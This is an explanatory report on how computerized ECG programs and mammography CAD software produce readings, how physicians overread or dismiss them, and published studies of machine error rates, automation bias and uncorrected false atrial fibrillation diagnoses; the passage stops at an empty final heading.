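# Physician Confirmation of Computerized ECG Readings and Mammography CAD Marks

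## What the machine produces and what the physician confirms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which a machine picks up through electrodes on the skin. Most machines now on sale can also print a diagnosis with the recording, such as "atrial fibrillation" or "inferior infarct" (damage to the lower wall of the heart). A physician reviews the printout and signs a report that keeps or changes these machine statements. Cardiologists call this review overreading. Radiologists look for breast cancer in X-ray images called mammograms. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software puts a symbol, or CAD mark, on each spot that it rates as suspicious, and the radiologist accepts or dismisses the mark. A physician makes the final decision in both jobs, but the machine contributes at a different stage in each, which is an important difference.

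### From the heartbeat to the machine statement

The standard ECG uses ten electrodes, four on the limbs and six across the chest. The machine uses the voltages between them to draw twelve curves, called leads, each showing the heartbeat from a different angle. A normal beat begins with a small bump, the P wave, as the electrical impulse crosses the two upper chambers of the heart (the atria). A tall, narrow spike, the QRS complex, follows as the impulse crosses the lower chambers (the ventricles). A broader T wave marks their recovery. A reader judging the rhythm first checks whether the time from one spike to the next, the RR interval, is regular.

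Macfarlane and Kennedy (2021), in *Automated ECG Interpretation*, trace computerized ECG reading to two laboratories in Washington, DC. Hubert Pipberger, a cardiologist at the Veterans Administration hospital, started in 1957 with three leads. His program gave each possible diagnosis a probability, and the probabilities had to add up to one. This could be confusing, because if a later ECG showed a new abnormality, the probability of the old one fell even though the patient still had it. In 1959 Cesar Caceres and his team at the National Institutes of Health used the twelve-lead ECG instead and wrote into their program the criteria that cardiologists already applied by eye.

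Computerized ECG reading still relies heavily on rules like Caceres's. Marquette introduced its 12SL program in 1980, and two years later built it into a machine that printed a reading at the bedside in under ten seconds. According to *The Computerized ECG* (Smulyan, 2018), computers were reading more than 100 million ECGs a year in the United States by 2018. *Automated ECG Report as a Factor in the Clinical Decision Pathway* gives the same number for the whole world in 2006, so it is safest to treat the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

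Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007), in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram*, divide computerized ECG analysis into five steps: acquiring and filtering the signal, sorting the beats and forming a representative beat, finding where each wave begins and ends, measuring the waves, and classifying the result. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019) describes in detail how the 12SL program carries out these steps.

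The program first finds the beats, and a mistake here carries through every later step. It filters out slow drift and fast noise, adds up the signal from all twelve leads, and counts a beat whenever the sum crosses a threshold. It then raises the threshold for 200 milliseconds to avoid counting the T wave as another beat.

Next the program groups the beats by shape, picks the type that best represents normal conduction, and overlays those beats. It keeps the median voltage at each instant to form a composite beat, so one beat distorted by a muscle twitch has little effect. In an example from GE Healthcare's guide, the voltages 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100 have a median of 10 but an average of 26. The program then locates the start and end of each wave on the composite beat and measures heights, widths and intervals. It also subtracts the composite QRS complex and T wave from the original recording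 and searches what remains for P waves, including any that a T wave had hidden.

The program then applies its diagnostic rules, most of which are thresholds. If each main beat follows a P wave of normal direction and the atria beat 60 to 100 times a minute, it prints "normal sinus rhythm" or "sinus rhythm"; above 100 it prints "sinus tachycardia". If the impulse takes 210 milliseconds or more to travel from atria to ventricles, it adds "with 1st degree AV block". A tiny difference in measurement can therefore change the diagnosis. Kligfield and colleagues point out that programs from different manufacturers can measure the same recordings differently enough to alter the interpretation.

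### Atrial fibrillation, and what a false diagnosis can do

In atrial fibrillation, the atria quiver instead of contracting in order. The P waves disappear, and the ventricles receive impulses at random, so the RR intervals vary without a pattern. The 12SL program tests for it only after failing to find a pacemaker rhythm, a normal sinus rhythm or any of three other rhythms. It then prints "atrial fibrillation" for an adult if the RR intervals are disorganized, their range exceeds 15 percent of their average, and it has detected no regular atrial rhythm. At 75 beats a minute, the average interval is 800 milliseconds, so the longest and shortest must differ by more than 120 milliseconds. An atrial rate above 400 a minute is also enough by itself.

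The rule's weak point is that it relies on the detector finding no P waves. A patient with a normal rhythm, a few early extra beats and P waves too faint to detect could also meet the rule.

Blood can pool and clot in atria that do not contract properly, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Physicians therefore give many patients with atrial fibrillation anticoagulants, or blood thinners, which make clots less likely but bleeding more likely. The benefit often outweighs the risk for a patient who has the condition and is at risk of stroke, but a patient with a false diagnosis takes on the risk of bleeding without any benefit. Schläpfer and Wellens (2017) warn more generally in *Computer Interpreted Electrocardiograms* that an inexperienced physician may accept a mistaken reading uncritically and expose the patient to useless investigations or dangerous treatment. False alarms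 are the main worry with these programs, whereas a machine reading of "normal" is usually right, according to *Diagnostic accuracy of the PMcardio smartphone application*, an evaluation of a phone-based ECG reader in primary care.

### What the physician has to go on

In the use that GE Healthcare registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), its 12SL program provides an initial ECG interpretation, which the physician may confirm, edit or delete. The reading is labeled "unconfirmed" until a physician has done so, according to the company's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Statement of Validation and Accuracy* (2007).

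The physician and the program work from different evidence. The physician can know about the patient's chest pain, drugs and past illnesses. This information matters because the ECG can be normal in a very sick person. In a study of 391,208 patients with heart attacks, cited by GE Healthcare, the first ECG was normal in 30,759, or about 8 percent. The program uses more of the recording. A developer of such software says in the podcast *Computerized ECG Interpretation Software* that most people look at two and a half seconds of each lead, with one longer strip at the bottom of the page, while the computer analyses all the leads for all ten seconds.

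The test for whether a machine statement is wrong depends on what the statement describes. A scan or a catheter examination can refute a statement about the heart muscle, such as one reporting an infarct or a thickened wall. For rhythms and purely descriptive phrases such as "left axis deviation", developers usually have no practical reference except a physician's reading, so they score a program on its agreement with cardiologists.

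In 1991 a large European project published a comparison of several programs, scoring each against both the patients' clinical diagnoses and the consensus of eight cardiologists. The results depended heavily on which reference was used. Macfarlane and Kennedy report that programs built on conventional criteria came closer to the cardiologists, while programs built on probabilities came closer to the clinical diagnoses. They give the example of a patient whose heart wall has thickened but whose ECG looks normal. The program built on conventional criteria and the cardiologist agree that the ECG is normal, and both miss the disease. An overreader who learned the same criteria that the programmers used is unlikely to catch such an error. Neural networks have the same problem when their developers train them on readings that cardiologists have signed.

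### Screening mammograms and CAD marks

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman who has no symptoms. A technologist compresses the breast and takes images, usually two of each side, and a radiologist searches them for masses and for microcalcifications, which are specks of calcium that sometimes accompany an early cancer. The woman then either waits until her next routine screen or is recalled for more tests, and the radiologist does not have to name a disease. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, 2009) describes an American study in which the recall rate started at 6.5 percent, or 65 of every 1,000 women. Most women who are recalled turn out not to have cancer.

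The search is hard because dense breast tissue and tumours both look white on the image. Nover and colleagues report that mammography found 87 percent of cancers in women with very fatty breasts and only 62.9 percent in women with extremely dense ones.

In June 1998, the FDA approved the first CAD system for mammograms, the ImageChecker, made by R2 Technology of California. It scanned the film with a laser, analyzed the digital signal for possible signs of cancer, and displayed the images on monitors with markers at the suspicious areas. According to the announcement (FDA, 1998), the radiologist first reviews the mammogram in the conventional way, then switches on the marks and rechecks the marked areas on the original film for anything missed.

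The agency wanted such a device because radiologists overlook things. It estimated that for every 80 cancers screening found, another 20 were missed and discovered later. About half of those 20 had visible features that the radiologist had overlooked, and the other half had features that looked benign. A mark can draw attention to a spot, but it gives no reason to think a benign-looking spot is malignant. If CAD prevented every oversight and changed nothing else, detection would rise from 80 to 90 in 100. The estimate from the manufacturer's studies was almost 88, which is close to that maximum. Reaching it would require radiologists to act on nearly every mark that fell on an overlooked cancer.

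Radiologists would have to dismiss many of the marks, because CAD produces more false marks than true ones, as Nover and colleagues note. CAD also leaves some suspicious areas unmarked. The radiologist therefore has to judge every mark, and must not drop her own finding just because the software did not mark it. The early system had few buyers until Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began to pay extra for its use.

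### Checking the machine and being checked by it

Mun, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, distinguish two uses of software in medical imaging. In computer-aided diagnosis, the software provides a diagnosis for a physician to review. In computer-aided detection, it highlights an area of concern without giving a diagnosis. They discuss only images, but an ECG program fits the first category because it produces a diagnosis that the physician then checks. Mammography CAD, by contrast, was designed to check for oversights after the radiologist has reached her own conclusion.

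Machine errors have different consequences in the two arrangements. A false machine statement on an ECG stays in the patient's record unless the overreader notices and removes it. A false CAD mark should require only a second look, and a missing one should leave the radiologist no worse off than if she had worked alone. This holds only if she reads the mammogram before seeing the marks, and if the marks do not change how carefully she looks or how readily she recalls patients. The order of work is partly a matter of habit, since a careful physician can also cover the machine statements on an ECG and read the curves first.

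The value of the human check also has to be measured differently for ECGs and CAD. For ECGs, the measure is how many wrong machine statements the physician corrects and how many correct ones the physician makes wrong. For CAD, the baseline is the radiologist reading alone, and the measure is how many more cancers she finds with the marks and how many more patients she recalls.

### Measures of accuracy, and automation bias

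Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags. If radiologists find 80 of 100 cancers, their sensitivity is 80 percent. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. If a clinic screens 1,000 healthy women and recalls 65, it has cleared 935, and its specificity is 93.5 percent.

Neither number tells a patient with a positive result how worried to be. For that one needs the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. Macfarlane and Kennedy work through a case. Among 10,000 people, 500 have an abnormality, and a program detects it with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80 percent each. It flags 400 of the 500 who have the abnormality. It also flags 20 percent of the 9,500 who do not, which makes 1,900 false alarms. The positive predictive value is

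400 / (400 + 1,900) = 17.4 percent.

More than four out of five alarms are therefore false, even though the program correctly classifies 80 percent of people with the abnormality and 80 percent of those without it. If the abnormality were ten times rarer, with 50 cases in the 10,000, the same program would raise 40 true alarms and 1,990 false ones, and the share of alarms that are true would fall to about 2 percent. Screening looks for a rare disease, so most CAD marks can be false even when the software finds most cancers.

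All of these measures apply to a machine, a physician, or the two together. Automation bias, which arises only when the two work together, is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to rely on the absence of one, despite visible evidence to the contrary. Suppose a physician reads 100 ECGs without any printout and gets 80 right. If she reads the same 100 with a wrong machine statement on each and gets 65 right, automation bias accounts for 15 of her 35 errors. She would have made the other 20 anyway, so counting how often physicians agree with a wrong machine statement overstates the bias unless someone also measures how they do alone.

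There is evidence that incorrect computer advice sways physicians reading ECGs. GE Healthcare's own validation document quotes a study of internal medicine residents whose reading generally improved with computer advice but who "were influenced significantly by incorrect advice". In mammography, the corresponding danger is largely that a radiologist will notice a faint shadow, see that the software has not marked it, and dismiss it. The rule that she must read the mammogram before seeing the marks gives her some protection, because she has already formed her own opinion. A physician who starts with the computer's printed ECG diagnosis does not have that protection.

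## How an ECG is overread and what physicians change

In a hospital, two physicians often read the same ECG. The doctor treating the patient reads it at the bedside and acts on it. Later an overreader, often a cardiologist who has never met the patient, edits the machine statements and signs the report.

Grauer (2016), in *Computerized ECG Interpretations*, describes a 78-year-old woman with chest pain that was not typical of heart disease. The machine printed sinus rhythm, a leftward axis (the overall direction in which the impulse crosses the ventricles) and an otherwise normal ECG. Grauer, who has written practical guides to ECG reading, disagrees that it was normal. In V1 and V2, the two chest leads beside the breastbone, the QRS complexes pointed only downward, possibly because of an old infarct. The T waves in V2 and V3 were unusually tall and pointed. Because the woman had chest pain,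 he worries most that the artery supplying the front of her heart was about to close, which would require immediate treatment.

### From the recording to the signature

Errors can occur before the program runs. Kligfield and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than two-thirds of the chest electrodes were within 1.25 inches of the correct spot. Misplaced chest electrodes can change the program's statements in up to 6 percent of recordings. A technician can also swap two cables. An alert overreader may recognize the swap from the wave shapes, especially with an older ECG for comparison, but sometimes the only remedy is to record the ECG again.

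The treating doctor usually has to act on the unconfirmed printout. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) cites a guideline target of ten minutes between the first ECG and the decision to treat a suspected heart attack. In a set of teaching cases for emergency doctors, McLaren (2022) describes a 50-year-old with chest pain on exertion whose ECG the machine labeled normal. The doctors also missed the signs of a blocked artery and waited for repeated blood tests. The patient had the artery reopened 22 hours after arriving. A cardiologist's correction the next day would have come too late to prevent the delay.

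The recording also goes to the overreader, the clinician who reads all the ECGs for a hospital or clinic. According to Grauer, this clinician usually has many ECGs to read, little time and often no clinical history. If the machine printed "normal ECG" and an experienced overreader agrees, the check may take two or three seconds. NewYork-Presbyterian (2005) stated that an attending cardiologist had checked every computer-read ECG at its Weill Cornell hospital for more than 25 years.

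The overreader marks the machine statements that are right, deletes or rewords the wrong ones, and adds whatever is missing. On the woman's report, Grauer would cross out "normal" and at least mention the possible old infarct. He thinks crossing out the word matters because the printout is a medical record. The reading is unconfirmed until the physician signs it, which makes it the final report.

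### Reading the tracing before the printout

Grauer recommends that non-experts work in a different order from experts. Non-experts should first cover the computer's reading and interpret the tracing themselves, preferably in writing. They then uncover the reading, compare each statement with their own findings, and delete, change or add statements as needed. If the reading includes something they did not see, they go back to the tracing and look for it.

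McLaren repeats this advice and reads every ECG in a fixed sequence. He checks the heart rate and rhythm first, then the intervals and the axis. Next he checks that the upward part of the QRS complex grows across the chest leads, and looks for unusually large or small voltages. He finishes with the T waves and the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. A reader who stopped after the rhythm and intervals would have found nothing wrong on the 78-year-old woman's ECG.

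Grauer lets experts look at the printout first. They can spend little time on the rate, intervals and axis, which computers measure well, but should slow down if the rhythm is not sinus or the computer reports an abnormality. He says this tripled his own reading speed. He makes this exception for experts because they don't use the printout to learn, and their reading is by definition the standard. This assumes that a wrong printout does not influence experts. Researchers can test that assumption by measuring how often experts correct wrong printouts.

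The woman's ECG shows another weakness in the shortcut. It meets both criteria, since the machine printed sinus rhythm and "normal", so it would get only a quick look. Grauer also takes extra care with patients who have chest pain, but an overreader without the clinical history would not know she had any.

One argument for covering the printout is Grauer's observation that less experienced readers become more accurate when they first make an honest attempt to read the ECG themselves. This is plausible, but it is a teacher's impression rather than the result of a controlled comparison.

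### What professional societies require

In their 2007 recommendations for the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and the Heart Rhythm Society, Kligfield and colleagues regard the computer's reading as an adjunct to the physician's and require a physician to overread every computer report. They also want trained observers to compare a patient's successive ECGs, even if the program offers its own comparison. In support, they cite a European test of 15 programs, in which the median program classified 91.3 percent of ECGs correctly and the median cardiologist 96.0 percent. They also cite a review that found computer assistance could improve less expert readers' performance.

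A Japanese task force took the same position in 2021, calling overreading by expert physicians essential (Katoh, Yashima and colleagues, *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*). In *The Role of an ECG Interpretation Algorithm*, GE HealthCare, which makes the 12SL program, relays the consensus that physicians should systematically overread all computer reports, without disputing it.

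Some researchers would exempt ECGs that the machine labels normal from physician review. Kraik and colleagues acknowledge that this would save physicians time, but object that it would increase the risk of a wrong reading. Reviewing these ECGs would usually change nothing, because a machine reading of "normal" is usually right, but the exceptions can be serious. Two of McLaren's ten patients had a dangerously narrowed coronary artery and an ECG that the machine had labeled normal.

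### What Medicare pays for

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, set out the basic rules for covering ECGs in *Electrocardiographic Services* (2004). Medicare covers an ECG when the patient has documented symptoms or another clinical reason for it, but generally not as a screening test. It also covers computer analysis, but only a physician may review and interpret the ECG.

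Medicare distinguishes an "interpretation and report" from a "review". Under a 1993 law, it must pay for ECG interpretation separately from the patient's visit. To receive that payment in an emergency department, a physician must write a complete report similar to a specialist's. A physician who only glances at the tracing and notes the result has done a review, which the payment for the visit already covers. Medicare gives "EKG-normal" as an example of a note that does not qualify. According to the American College of Emergency Physicians' *X-Ray EKG FAQ*, a report may include the rhythm, rate, axis and intervals, any abnormal waves or segments, and a comparison with earlier ECGs.

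The machine's reading does not count as the physician's report. *ECG Interpretation Requires 93010*, an item in a billing newsletter, explains that the fee for recording the ECG already covers the machine's reading, so the physician must document that she interpreted the tracing herself. It is less clear whether she may simply sign "agree" under the machine's text. According to ED Coding and Reimbursement Alert, a strict insurer would probably refuse to pay for this, but Medicare should accept it in a hospital where the specialists do the same.

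Medicare normally pays for only one interpretation of an emergency patient's ECG. *X-rays or EKGs Furnished to Emergency Room Patients* (2020), guidance from the Medicare claims processor Palmetto GBA, describes the aim as paying for the interpretation that doctors used to diagnose and treat the patient. A cardiologist who overreads the ECG after the patient has gone home may therefore not be paid if the emergency doctor has already written a full report.

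Medicare pays physicians little to read an ECG. The *Kardia 12L Reimbursement Guide 2026*, published by the portable ECG device maker AliveCor, lists Medicare's national average payment as $15.36 for an ECG with interpretation and $7.01 for the recording alone, which leaves $8.35 for the physician's reading. She earns the same whether she changes the machine's text or keeps it. The rules ensure that she produces a document, but a claims processor cannot tell from it how carefully she looked at the tracing.

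### How often the machine is wrong

Published error rates range from about 2 percent of ECGs to almost half. Much of the difference comes from which patients the researchers included and what they counted as an error.

According to Kraik and colleagues' summary, Guglin and Thatai (2006) found errors in the computer readings of 206 of 2,072 ECGs, or about 10 percent. The computer reported an acute heart attack on 19 ECGs, and 11 of these were false alarms.

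In 2005, Poon, Okin and Kligfield published a study of rhythm errors made by the 12SL program at NewYork-Presbyterian. The program's rhythm statement needed revision in 13.2 percent of 4,297 consecutive ECGs. Almost half of the errors involved the 343 patients with pacemakers, implanted devices that trigger the heartbeat with electrical pulses. Modern pacemakers' pulses are so small and short that the program often missed them, and its rhythm statement was wrong for 258 of these patients. Among the other patients, the error rate was 7.8 percent.

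The computer's accuracy also depends on the rhythm. Shah and Rubin (2007), in *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm*, compared the computer's readings with those of two expert overreaders on 2,112 ECGs. The computer correctly identified 95.0 percent of sinus rhythms but only 53.5 percent of other rhythms. Its overall accuracy was 88.0 percent because most patients had a sinus rhythm. At these rates, it would misread about 6 percent of ECGs in a clinic where 2 percent of patients had another rhythm, and about 22 percent in a clinic where 40 percent did.

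Two recent studies found very different error rates, partly because they tested different groups of people. Katoh and colleagues examined 50,000 consecutive ECGs from medical check-ups, where most people are healthy, and judged the machine's diagnosis inappropriate in 1,108, or 2.2 percent. Kraik and colleagues recruited 526 adults with cardiovascular complaints and found that the machine misread about 39 percent of their ECGs. The error rate was 46 percent among patients aged 60 or over and 32 percent among younger patients.

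Kraik and colleagues also used a strict standard, counting an ECG as misread if the machine's reading had even one false or missing finding. The findings included a slow heartbeat, unusual voltages and the axis, as well as heart attacks. Specially trained medical students read each ECG first, and two cardiologists then checked the students' interpretation without seeing the machine's. The paper reports 208 misread ECGs but classifies the errors in only 193. Of these, 112 had a missed abnormality and 111 a false one, so at least 30 had both.

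The machine missed signs of ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, in 43 ECGs and reported them falsely in 31. Ischemia errors therefore affected at most 14 percent of the 526 patients. That is still worrying, but it is much lower than 39 percent and is a better measure of the danger to patients.

*Errors of Computer Electrocardiography* (1997) used an even broader definition and reported the highest rate. A single cardiologist reviewed 6,938 computer readings and found that 48.4 percent needed at least one correction, most often to a statement about T waves. Because there was only one reviewer, the result depends heavily on what that person considered worth correcting.

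The kind of error also varies with the patients. At the Japanese check-ups, the most common error was a false diagnosis of a heart attack, which accounted for 29.3 percent of the misread ECGs. Katoh and colleagues suspect that programmers sometimes make the criteria broad on purpose to avoid missing something important. Most of the 54 errors involving atrial fibrillation were also false alarms.

In a cardiology clinic, by contrast, 51 of 272 misread ECGs showed atrial fibrillation that the machine had missed. Such a clinic sees more patients with the condition, so the program has more chances to miss it. Katoh and colleagues report several patients whose atrial fibrillation went untreated for a long time because the machine had printed "normal sinus rhythm".

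### What physicians changed at Cedars-Sinai

Error studies use a special panel of readers, whereas *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) examined what physicians change in ordinary work. It compared the 12SL program's text with the signed text for 159,630 ECGs from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, recorded from 2011 to 2023. Physicians had changed 49,889 of the reports, or 31.3 percent.

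This figure counts every report whose text was changed, so it doesn't measure how many reports were wrong. Physicians typed their changes freely, and a reworded phrase counted as much as a deleted diagnosis of infarct. Nobody judged whether the machine or the physician was right, and physicians may also have missed errors in the reports they signed unchanged.

The rate also doesn't represent the whole hospital, which recorded 769,088 ECGs in those years. Eight physicians had read so many that the researchers randomly selected 10,000 reports from each, and these 80,000 reports make up half the sample. The researchers also excluded physicians with extremely high modification rates, such as those who changed more than 95 percent of their reports.

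Chiu and colleagues then searched the modified reports for 69 diagnostic terms. Physicians most often deleted "inferior infarct", which they removed from 1,925 reports (32.0 percent of the modified reports in which the machine had printed it), and "anterior infarct", which they removed from 1,371 (44.6 percent). The percentages would be lower across all signed reports, because physicians left every infarct statement in the unmodified reports.

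Physicians deleted terms related to ischemia, including infarcts, 7,290 times and added them only 869 times. The obvious explanation is that the program reports too many infarcts, which would match the false heart attack readings at the Japanese check-ups.

Overreaders may also notice a false statement on the page more easily than a missing one. In Kraik's study, cardiologists read the ECGs without seeing the machine's reading, and judged by their readings, the program missed ischemia more often than it reported it falsely. The program and patients were different, so the contrast is only weak evidence.

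For some other findings, physicians added far more than they deleted. Pacemaker terms appeared in 1,133 of the modified reports before review and 2,669 afterwards, so the program still had difficulty with pacemaker signals. Physicians most often added "prolonged QT interval", in 2,565 reports. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, and a very long one can precede a dangerous rhythm. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the program may omit the statement because its threshold is too cautious, because other abnormalities suppress the statement, or because it measures the interval badly.

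"Sinus rhythm" was among both the most frequent additions and the most frequent deletions. Physicians added it to 1,619 reports and removed it from 1,245.

Chiu and colleagues also compared physicians by experience and suggest that more experienced ones may check the computer's reading more closely or override it with more confidence. But the share of reports changed did not rise steadily with experience. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7 percent of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5 percent, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4 percent. Since eight people signed half the reports, the habits of one or two of them could shift a whole group's figure.

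### Why the modification rate fell

The modification rate fell from 42.2 percent in 2011–12 to 18.4 percent in 2023. Chiu and colleagues suggest that improvements in the 12SL program may have caused the drop, since physicians modified reports from newer versions less often. Their yearly figures, with the most common version in each period, follow.

| Years | Reports in the sample | Modification rate | Most common 12SL version |
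|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 49,185 | 42.2% | 20 (62% of reports) |
| 2013–14 | 13,110 | 30.9% | 22 (44%) |
| 2015–16 | 9,600 | 47.6% | 22 (88%) |
| 2017–18 | 10,838 | 39.4% | 22 (72%) |
| 2019–20 | 11,973 | 21.7% | 22 (65%) |
| 2021–22 | 23,343 | 25.6% | 23 (51%) |
| 2023 | 41,572 | 18.4% | 23 (98%) |

The decline was uneven, and new software cannot explain all of it. Between 2015–16 and 2019–20, the share of reports that physicians modified fell by more than half, although version 22 produced most of the reports in both periods. Version 23 produced only 14 percent of the 2019–20 reports. Even if physicians had signed every version 23 report unchanged, they would have modified only about 25 percent of the rest, compared with 47.6 percent earlier. Different physicians may have been reading by then, or the patients or the hospital's preferred wording may have changed. Physicians may also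 have become less careful. Chiu and colleagues could not separately account for staff turnover or changes in hospital practice.

The modification rate, the share of reports that physicians change, can fall because the software improved or because physicians checked less carefully. Suppose the software makes an error in 40 of every 100 reports, and physicians correct 30 of the 40 and never alter a correct report. The modification rate is 30 percent, and 10 errors remain. If better software halves the number of errors to 20 and physicians still correct three-quarters of them, they change 15 reports and leave 5 errors. If the software stays the same but physicians check less carefully and correct only 15 of the 40 errors, they also change 15 reports but leave 25 errors. The modification rate is 15 percent in both cases, and telling them apart requires checking the signed reports against an independent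 reading.

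## How often wrong ECG statements survive the physician's check

Several research teams have independently checked how often physicians correct one machine statement, "atrial fibrillation", when it is wrong. They collected ECGs on which a program had printed the statement, had experts reread the tracings, and searched the patients' records to see whether the physician had noticed the errors. Published correction rates, the share of wrong statements that physicians corrected, range from about half to more than nine in ten.

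Atrial fibrillation suits this method because an expert can usually judge it from the tracing alone, and because a false diagnosis leaves prescriptions and referrals in the patient's records. But those records cannot show whether the printout caused the physician's mistake. To find out, other researchers gave physicians ECGs with and without machine statements and compared the readings.

### False atrial fibrillation in patient records

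Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, gathered 2,298 ECGs that a program had labeled atrial fibrillation, from 1,085 patients. Rereading showed that 442 of the labels (19 percent) were wrong. The mislabeled ECGs came from 382 patients (35 percent). The share of patients is higher probably because those who really had atrial fibrillation had more ECGs each.

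The physician who ordered the ECG left the wrong diagnosis in place in 92 of the 382 patients (24 percent). Thirty-nine patients then received treatment they did not need, including anticoagulants and drugs to control heart rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests.

In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) report that the misdiagnosis changed the management of 42 percent of the patients. That figure refers to 39 of the 92 patients whose physician missed the machine's error. Applying it to all 382 patients whose ECG the machine misread would overstate the harm, since only 10 percent of them received wrong treatment.

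Forty-three patients were left with a wrong final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the form that comes and goes. This diagnosis is hard to rule out later, because an ECG with a normal rhythm may have been recorded between episodes. Lindow and colleagues remark that a diagnosis tends to stay with a patient and can influence treatment long afterwards. Wang, Seow and colleagues (2017) write in *Rhythmic chaos*, a set of three case reports, that cardiologists often receive referrals for atrial fibrillation that only the computer had diagnosed.

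In *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012), two cardiologists reread 10,279 ECGs from a hospital. The computer program had falsely reported atrial fibrillation on 98 and missed it on 119. Of these 217 errors, 17 (7.8 percent) went uncorrected. Some of the 17 led to inappropriate tests or treatment, but none did serious harm.

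This high correction rate overstates how often physicians corrected the errors. Bae and colleagues counted an error as corrected if the ordering physician corrected it or if the machine gave the right reading on a repeat ECG. Lindow and colleagues report the correction rate in the same study as 85 percent, which would fit the false alarms alone if they made up 15 of the 17 uncorrected errors.

### Twelve patients in southern Sweden

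Lindow and colleagues studied primary care, where the doctor reading the ECG is a generalist. The 31 primary health care centers in Region Kronoberg, in southern Sweden, all use the same ECG system and store their recordings in one database. In the first half of 2016, the program reported atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter in 988 adults, counting only each adult's first such ECG. In atrial flutter the atria beat very fast but regularly, and doctors prescribe anticoagulants for it as they do for atrial fibrillation.

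Two experienced readers reviewed all 988 ECGs, and a specialist in rhythm disorders also assessed the ones with a wrong diagnosis. The three agreed that the machine was wrong in 89 cases, or 9 percent. The error rate was much higher for flutter (27 of 80 statements) than for fibrillation (62 of 908).

Extra beats in an otherwise normal rhythm accounted for about half of the errors. Some of these tracings would be hard for a human to read too, such as one with small P waves that showed best in a single chest lead. Other errors came from movement. One patient had moved a leg during the recording, and the program misread the resulting ripples as flutter waves. Lead I showed no ripples because it measures the voltage between the two arms, which the left leg does not affect, so a reader who compared the leads could have worked out what had happened. One tracing labeled "atrial fibrillation" actually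 showed something worse, ventricular tachycardia, which is a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm that starts in the lower chambers.

The primary care doctor's own reading was available for 77 of the 89 patients. The doctor corrected the machine in 41 cases and accepted its error in 36 (47 percent). Twelve patients started anticoagulants for a condition they did not have. Doctors also sent ten patients to an emergency department and one for cardioversion, a procedure that resets the heart's rhythm, usually with an electric shock.

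None of the twelve had a major bleed on record, but twelve people are too few to show the risk. Lindow and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients a year on anticoagulants. At that rate, twelve patients treated for a year would have about 0.35 to 0.5 major bleeds on average, so the most likely number is zero. Five of the twelve got the right diagnosis later, either at a follow-up visit or from the regional service that supervises anticoagulant treatment.

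The correction rate in Kronoberg is based on what doctors wrote down, so it excludes cases in which a doctor doubted the machine but did not record her own reading. Only eight patients were missing for this reason, and another four because the researchers could not retrieve their records. Even if doctors had corrected the machine for all twelve, 40 percent of the errors would still have gone uncorrected.

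### Treating cardiologists, overreaders and other physicians

Bogun's and Lindow's studies both measured how often wrong statements got past the doctor who ordered the ECG or saw the patient. There is less evidence on overreaders.

In *Accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation by cardiologists in the setting of incorrect computer analysis* (2006), Anh, Krishnan and Bogun returned to the ECGs from Bogun's study and grouped the physicians by role. Cardiologists treating the patient corrected 94 percent of the wrong statements. Cardiologists who were only overreading corrected 72 percent, hardly better than the 71 percent for physicians in other specialties.

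The second of these figures means that cardiologists who were reviewing the printout for errors missed more than a quarter of the false diagnoses. This raises doubts about the usual arrangement in hospitals, in which a cardiologist who has never met the patient signs the final report. It is also relevant to Grauer's advice that experts may look at the printout first, since their reading is the standard. Some of the cardiologists might have misread those tracings without the printout, but the readings they signed were still wrong.

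A later study, *A deep neural network for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation outperforms a conventional algorithm* (Smith, Rapin and colleagues, 2019), had similar findings. It examined the ECG program Veritas's readings of 24,123 consecutive ECGs before and after physicians overread them. When Veritas was wrong about atrial fibrillation, the reading after the physician's review was right only 62 percent of the time (uncertainty range 52 to 71 percent). A newer program, Cardiologs, got 90 percent of the same ECGs right without any physician. This comparison favors Cardiologs because it includes only ECGs that Veritas got wrong, and any competent program that fails on different tracings would do well on them.

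The table gives the share of wrong machine statements that survived in each study.

| Study | Who checked the machine | Errors counted | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | Physician who ordered the ECG | False atrial fibrillation, 382 patients | 24% |
| Anh and colleagues | Cardiologist treating the patient | Same ECGs as Bogun | 6% |
| Anh and colleagues | Overreading cardiologist | Same ECGs as Bogun | 28% |
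| Anh and colleagues | Other physician | Same ECGs as Bogun | 29% |
| Bae and colleagues | Ordering physician or a repeat machine reading | False and missed atrial fibrillation, 217 ECGs | 8% |
| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care physician | False atrial fibrillation or flutter, 77 patients | 47% |
| Smith and colleagues | Overreading physician | Veritas errors about atrial fibrillation | 38% |

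Most of these studies leave out both the cases the machine missed and the statements it got right. Bogun and Lindow started from ECGs that the machine had labeled atrial fibrillation, so they didn't count patients whose atrial fibrillation it missed. The researchers also searched the records only of patients whom the machine had misread. In Kronoberg, 899 statements were right, and nobody checked how many of those physicians had changed to something wrong. The studies therefore give a correction rate but no wrongful override rate, which is the share of correct machine statements that physicians make wrong.

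### Whether the printout causes the mistake

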